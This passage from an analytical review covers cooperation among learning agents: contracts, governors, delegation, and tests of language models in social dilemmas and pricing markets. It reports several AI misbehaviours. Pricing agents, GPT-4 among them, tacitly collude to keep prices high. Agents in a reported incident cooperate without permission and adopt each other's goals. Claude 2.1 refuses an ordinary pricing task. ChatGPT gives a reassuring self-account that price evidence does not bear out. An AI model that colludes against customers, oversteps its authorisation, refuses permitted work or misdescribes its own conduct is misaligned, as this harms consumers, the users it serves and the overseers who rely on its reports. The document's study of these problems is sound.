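*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) shows when partner choice makes cooperation worthwhile. In its model, each agent has a single probability of cooperating, and a pair stays together only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise, each draws a new partner from the population.

Let y be the probability that her present partner cooperates, and μ the average of y across the population. If Ann defects, she always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. If she cooperates, she keeps her partner with probability y and draws a new one with probability 1 − y. Her next partner's average probability of cooperating is then

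average of [y² + (1 − y)μ] = μ + variance of y

By cooperating, Ann therefore improves her next partner by exactly the variance of y, a measure of how much the agents differ. In an episode of two rounds, she incurs the cost c of cooperating in both rounds but gets the better partner only in the second. Learning moves her towards cooperation if

b × variance of y > 2c

where b is the benefit of a partner's cooperation. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, so b has to be more than 12.5 times c. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet. But if all agents cooperate equally often, the variance is zero and no benefit is large enough, because any new partner is as good as the old one.

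Keeping a pair together only when both have defected works equally well over two rounds, since it leaves defectors stuck with each other. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population ends up defecting. (Staying together does not help here because these agents do not react to each other's moves.)

Agents that know nothing about a new partner may defect at first even if they cooperate later. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) let agents learn both how to play and when to leave. The agents learned to defect in their first interactions, stay with their partner anyway, and only later reciprocate and leave defectors. Every new partnership therefore starts with a period of mutual harm, which does more damage overall if partnerships are short.

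### Signing a contract

An agent that cannot find a better partner might be able to pay its current partner to cooperate. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose a contract, which takes effect only if every other agent accepts it. The contract sets payments between the agents based on their actions. The payments always add up to zero, so the contract redistributes reward without creating any. After accepting the contract, each agent can still take any action.

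Their simplest example is a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player a fine. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of 2.5 changes the game as follows.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the fines cancel out. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any fine above 2 would have this effect. Both players have a reason to sign, because without the contract they would defect and earn 1 each.

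Contracts can also help when cooperation would leave one agent worse off. In Cleanup, a selfish agent would not commit to cleaning the river while others eat the apples, but it might if the others committed to giving it some of their reward. Voluntary gifts do not solve the problem, because an agent that has already benefited from the cleaning has no reason to give any reward away.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can observe the full state of the game and the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. This result is much stronger than the folk theorem, which allows cooperation but also many worse outcomes.

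The proof depends on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as they would be without one, and the proposer keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. Suppose Ann proposes the fine together with a payment of 2 from Bob to her on signing. Both then cooperate, and Ann ends up with 5, as much as she could have got by exploiting Bob, while he gets 1, the same as he would have had without a contract.

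In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma with standard learning methods. They did worse in larger versions of Cleanup, probably because the proposer had to judge contracts before the agents had learned how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents in two stages. The agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which ones to propose and accept while their play stayed fixed. In the more complex games, two-stage training matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise the total reward, except in Harvest with two agents, where the agents had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma to solve.

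The agents chose the terms within limits the researchers had set. In Cleanup, for example, they could negotiate only the price per piece of waste. The environment collected every payment automatically, so no agent could sign and then refuse to pay. Outside a simulation, someone would have to detect breaches and collect the money. The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can propose, because an agent may then use its own contract to improve its bargaining position when another agent makes an offer.

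Agents could also create the enforcer themselves. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) draws on Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people leave a state of constant conflict by submitting to a sovereign. Long's Q-learners anticipate each other's learning and can establish, by majority vote, a sovereign that changes their rewards. With both additions, they learned to cooperate in a game where ordinary Q-learners had struggled to do so.

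### Forbidding some actions

A fine works only on an agent that cares about the payment. *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, by Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, considers platforms whose operators cannot know whether the agents care. On a stock exchange, for example, trading programs belong to many firms, and the regulator wants to prevent sudden crashes without taking over the programs. Oesterle and colleagues therefore add a governor, a separate learning agent that decides which actions to forbid.

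Before each step, the governor observes the state of the whole system and gives every agent a set of allowed actions. The agents choose from these sets by their own rules, and the platform makes all other actions impossible. The governor then receives a reward between 0 and 1 that measures how well the system meets the operator's objective. It uses reinforcement learning to improve its restrictions, but it never learns the agents' goals.

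In the experiments, agents sit in a circle and each plays one of several cards. Each agent sees only its two neighbours, and earns 1 if its card matches both of theirs. The governor earns 1 if all the cards match and 0 otherwise. Oesterle and colleagues compared this system with one that had no governor and with a "full control" system, in which the agents, like the governor, were rewarded only when every card matched.

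With five agents and three cards, all three systems learned the task, though the one without a governor was less reliable. With 15 agents and seven cards, the agents without a governor never matched all their cards, and full control did about half as well as the governed system. With 20 agents and ten cards, only the governed system succeeded, and only in four of ten runs. In those runs, all cards matched in at least roughly 15 to 20% of steps.

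Oesterle and colleagues conclude that leaving the agents some freedom works better than dictating their actions. With ten cards, their governor forbade about 50% of the actions, whereas one that dictated every move would forbid 90%. Their governor received no reward for leaving the agents a choice.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two systems restricted the agents about equally. The governor under full control was free to allow several actions, and in the larger games it did. The systems differed in the feedback agents received. An agent that learns whether it matches its neighbours can make progress long before the whole circle agrees. The figure of 50% is also hard to interpret, because the governors started with random rules that forbade about half of all actions. A governor that almost never earns a reward has little to learn from and may stay near its starting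 point.

The card game is also a coordination problem in which everyone wants the same outcome, so no agent would use its freedom to exploit the others. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, forbidding defection amounts to full control because it leaves each agent only one move. In larger dilemmas, a rule can leave agents more choices. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples, Christoffersen and colleagues used contracts that charge an agent for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. A governor could forbid the same act and leave the agents free to do everything else.

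Under the charge, an agent can still pick the apple if it values the apple more than the payment, while the ban stops even an agent that ignores payments. Pacheco (2004), in *Autonomy in an organizational context*, prefers the first approach. Her model of an organisation describes how the holder of each role should behave and sets sanctions for deviating, but does not make deviation impossible. Members also arrange their dealings through contracts they are free to make.

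### A comparison with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these arrangements on the same agents. It used four social dilemmas and six versions of language models released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. In a single encounter without any of these arrangements, the newer models nearly always defected.

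One arrangement was mediation, in which players can let a third party move for them according to a plan everyone has seen. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If Ann delegates, Bob gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for himself. For both mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, and the models then voted on which to use.

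The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and let the more successful ones make up a growing share of the population.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
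| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Changing partners, with each partner's record visible** | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| **The same, with the records of past partners too** | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the large differences between them must come from how the models use them. With contracts and mediation, one good proposal is often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good for a player as any other choice, whatever the others did. Under such a contract, a player doesn't have to guess what the others intend. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts before selection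 but equally well afterwards.

The near-perfect results after selection describe the models that remained. Selection did not teach the weaker models to cooperate. It removed them.

Reputation was surprisingly bad at sustaining cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, and seeing more of the record reduced cooperation further. Other forms of reputation may work better. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a study in which self-interested language-model agents sustained cooperation through gossip, with each agent reading the others' messages before it acted.

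Payoffs can also be unequal when the overall average is high. Under contracts, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

### Whether restrictions reduce autonomy

All these arrangements limit what an agent can do or make some of its options less attractive. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that a group can increase its members' autonomy even as it limits them. Their later work, *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, helps explain how. In it, they say that an agent has the power to achieve a goal when its abilities and resources put its chance of success above some threshold.

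Suppose Ann wants to earn 3 a round by cooperating with Bob, and the threshold is 90%. If Bob cooperates 60% of the time, Ann does not have this power. Once both have signed the contract with the fine, Bob earns more by cooperating, whatever Ann does. She can then reach her goal without relying on his goodwill, as long as he follows his own interest.

Ann also has to know that Bob will cooperate. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that an agent unaware of a power does not really have it, because the agent will not try to use it. A contract that Ann and Bob have both read, or a mediator's published plan, is therefore more useful to Ann than Bob's private intention to cooperate.

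Ann's gain comes from the restriction on Bob. If a governor forbade only Ann to defect, Bob could defect every time and leave her with nothing. Her own restriction helps her only because it persuades Bob to accept his.

The fines make Ann less dependent on Bob but more dependent on the enforcer that collects them. This fits Castelfranchi's view that autonomy is always autonomy from someone. This is a good exchange if the enforcer is more reliable than Bob, but an enforcer that fails or takes sides can harm every agent that relies on it. Partner choice requires no enforcer, but an agent needs other partners to turn to.

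Steiner and Stewart (2009) make the stronger claim that people need to accept the constraints of social structures to be fully autonomous, because these structures make possible forms of shared meaning that individuals could not reach alone. Contracts do something similar on a small scale. An agent in Cleanup can clean the river without a contract, but it needs one to sell its cleaning. A contract therefore adds to the agent's executive autonomy but not to its motivational autonomy.

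Some restrictions do not extend an agent's autonomy. When Bob pays Ann 2 for signing, he still ends up with 1, and he loses money if he defects. He can refuse a contract that would leave him worse off, but this right does not guarantee him a share of the gain. A trading program under a governor cannot refuse the governor's restrictions. If the governor forbids a profitable order, the program is better off only if it gains more from the limits on its rivals than it loses by giving up the order.

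## What people still decide when agents cooperate on their own

A trading program that cooperates without supervision still acts on someone's behalf. Its owner doesn't have to choose its actions, but someone must still decide whether to use the program, what it should aim for, and whose losses matter.

### Letting an agent play one's part

Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, tested what happens when people delegate their moves to autonomous agents. In their collective-risk game, six players pay into a shared pool, and if the total is too small, they have a 90% chance of losing what they kept.

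In one condition, each participant picked one of five ready-made agents and could then only watch. Three of the agents paid 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. A fourth paid only if the other five players had together paid 10 units or less in the previous round, and a fifth only if they had paid 10 or more. In another condition, participants designed their own agents. They set an opening payment, a threshold, and what to pay when the others' total in the previous round was above, equal to or below that threshold. In the mixed condition, three people played with three designed agents taken from successful groups, without knowing which players were agents.

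| Players | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Six people** | 12 | 8 |
| **Six ready-made agents** | 15 | 13 |
| **Six agents designed by participants** | 8 | 7 |
| **Three people and three agents** | 16 | 11 |

Participants most often picked the agent that always paid 2 and the one that made up for low payments. Fewer picked the agent that never paid than the behaviour of the all-human groups had suggested. A single agent that never pays makes a group of steady payers miss the 120-unit target, because the other five, paying 2 a round, contribute only 100 units. If one of those five pays 4 a round instead, the group just reaches the target.

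Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegating to an agent helps because people have to think the whole game through at the start and commit to a strategy they cannot change after a disappointment.

The evidence for this is weak. Agents reached the target in 20 of 23 groups and people in 8 of 12. If delegation made no difference, a gap this large in the agents' favour would still occur by chance about one time in six. The all-human groups also came from an earlier experiment. The agents could not take the round number into account, so none of them could pay for nine rounds and skip the tenth, as Qwen did in the later experiment with language models.

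A later review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), agrees that delegation can act as a commitment and limit emotional reactions, but adds that it can make people more selfish or more willing to cheat. There is still little direct evidence on delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which gave the AI authority to decide. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, note that people increasingly consult language models about health, law and money, but that evidence of people handing over the decision itself is uneven.

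Most participants in both delegation conditions said they would rather play the game themselves next time, though those who had designed their agents were more willing to delegate again. People also blamed the agents for failure. In the mixed groups that missed the target, 80% of participants thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

### How sellers' programs keep prices high

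Everyone with something to lose in the collective-risk game is also a player. When sellers cooperate, their customers bear the cost.

Much of the research on this uses one model market, in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If each seller charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both sellers would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. But if one seller charges 1.93, the other can earn 41.2 by charging 1.66, which leaves the first with 20.

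The sellers therefore face a social dilemma. They can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is above about 0.4, by the same calculation as for grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At that price, the sellers together earn 22.9 more than at the competitive price, while their customers lose 38.8 from paying more and buying less.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learners in this market. Each chose among 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period, so its table covered 225 situations. The agents could not communicate, had no prior information about the market, and explored less over time. They usually needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. They then earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, depending on how fast they learned and how long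 they explored.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for one period. The other agent responded by cutting its price too, and both prices then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. For example, when both agents had been charging 1.78, the second dropped its price to about 1.54. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average in such cases. The agents never learned grim trigger, a strategy that works badly when agents explore.

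Two checks support the view that the threat of retaliation kept the agents' prices high. Agents without memory cannot retaliate, and they earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Agents with a discount factor of 0.35 give little weight to later retaliation, and their share of the extra profit fell to 16%. Adding sellers reduced the share less, from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

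### Whether the price war deters anyone

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that these price wars are punishments. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, froze them and found the same pattern after a forced price cut. But when they forced one agent to raise its price, the other still cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the agents returned to the same long-run prices from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

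They also calculated the best response to each frozen agent. A single price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but an agent that planned a series of prices could raise its profit by 17.5% on average. Prices in these pairs stayed high because neither agent had discovered such a plan. The memoryless Q-learners that keep cooperating do so for a similar reason, since they rarely test defection properly.

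Calvano and colleagues counter that after a small forced cut, both agents went on to price below the cut itself, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to their usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also accept that a genuine punishment rule may react to any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. Their series of prices that makes cheating profitable despite the punishment is harder to explain away, because such a punishment does not deter a seller who looks far enough ahead.

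The dispute makes no immediate difference to customers, who pay the same high price either way. It matters more when sellers change partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen agents from separate training runs, the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A seller that buys a program trained elsewhere may therefore find that it competes at first. If the program keeps learning, it can recover some of the lost cooperation, though this took tens of thousands of periods in the original experiment.

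### Language models that set prices

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. When the prompt repeated the importance of profit, their profits came close to the monopoly level. When it instead mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price. A newer model, GPT-5.2, charged an average of 1.79 with the first prompt.

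The agents' written plans occasionally mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set a higher price. When they inserted a plan to undercut the rival, it set a lower one. These results are better evidence that the plans affected prices than the text of the plans alone.

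Competing firms are unlikely to use identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient agent, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **Two patient agents, one with less market data** | 7% |
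| **One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **A larger and a smaller model, both patient** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

Differences in patience, information or learning method weakened cooperation, but a difference in model size did not. Using models from different companies may not protect customers either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) filled four-seller markets with inexpensive models from four companies. Markets of four Claude agents earned 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets earned none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average than uniform ones, although those with one agent from each company were.

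Gemini had the highest prices both at the start and once prices settled, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. A regulator that held the price leader responsible would therefore penalise a firm that earned less than its followers.

How a firm connects the model to the market can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose one price each period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically chose probabilities for a range of prices, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An auditor who read only the prompt and tested only the model could miss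 this difference.

### How far the results reach real markets

Some early findings probably exaggerate the danger from simple learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) estimates that training the Q-learners would take dozens of years in a real market, though it finds that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Most of the standard learning methods that Bichler and colleagues tested ended up close to the competitive price.

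Language models do not need the long training, and some firms already use them for pricing. Keppo and colleagues mention Delta Airlines, which announced that generative AI would set some of its domestic fares. They add that such uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so the field evidence concerns older software. Besides the German petrol stations mentioned earlier, Lee cites a study of Amazon sellers whose repricing patterns are consistent with tacit collusion. Neither case shows how language models behave in real markets, where demand shifts, costs differ and new sellers enter. In the Q-learning experiments, a seller that came and went at random reduced collusion more than uncertain demand or unequal costs did.

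### Choosing the moves and choosing who counts

The sellers in these examples had at least authorised their programs to set prices. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reported that agents meant to work separately had cooperated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

People who don't direct an agent's every move can still decide which goals it pursues, which partners it may work with and which outsiders it must consider. Participants who picked an agent to play the collective-risk game did not choose each move, but they did choose how their agent would treat the group. A shop owner who tells a program to maximise profit also lets the program choose the moves, but leaves the customers out of the goal, perhaps without noticing.

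This omission is easy to measure in the model market. Suppose each agent's goal were the sellers' joint profit minus w times the customers' losses. At w = 0, the agents should prefer the monopoly price to the competitive one. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price gains the sellers 22.9 and loses the customers 38.8, so the preference reverses once w is above 22.9/38.8, or about 0.59. The agents can learn how prices affect profits and losses, but not what w should be.

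One argument for leaving such decisions to the agents is that people often make them badly. The human instruction to maximise profit ignored customers, and an agent with some concern for outsiders might have corrected that. An older model, Claude 2.1, did something like this when Fish and colleagues tested it as a price-setter. In two of three runs it refused to continue, explaining in one case that its advice might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. But the test had only one seller, so collusion was impossible, and the refusal left the user without a price.

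A second argument is that agents can learn things their owners cannot know in advance. Q-learners that chose their own partners learned from experience which to avoid, and a fixed list of approved partners would have gone out of date as soon as a partner on it changed its behaviour.

This second argument applies to an agent's partners but not to outsiders. An agent has a reason to notice a bad partner, who lowers its reward, but a selling agent earns more reward when customers pay too much. Retaliation, reputation and partner choice protect those who can respond, while a customer facing two expensive sellers can only pay or do without. The same reasoning can lead to an agent like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless of what it does.

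People also have to decide who is responsible for the harm. Competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes, and it isn't clear that two programs that never communicate have made one. Their owners may not have intended any harm either. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." If owners remain responsible, they need a say in how their programs behave.

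People therefore have stronger reasons to keep control of decisions about outsiders than of decisions about partners. An owner or regulator can do this without approving each price, by capping prices, limiting what agents see of their rivals, or having a governor of the kind described earlier forbid certain moves. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should judge such systems by the prices they produce, since nobody can yet reliably explain how the models reach them. Asking the agent about its behavior is no substitute for checking its prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.
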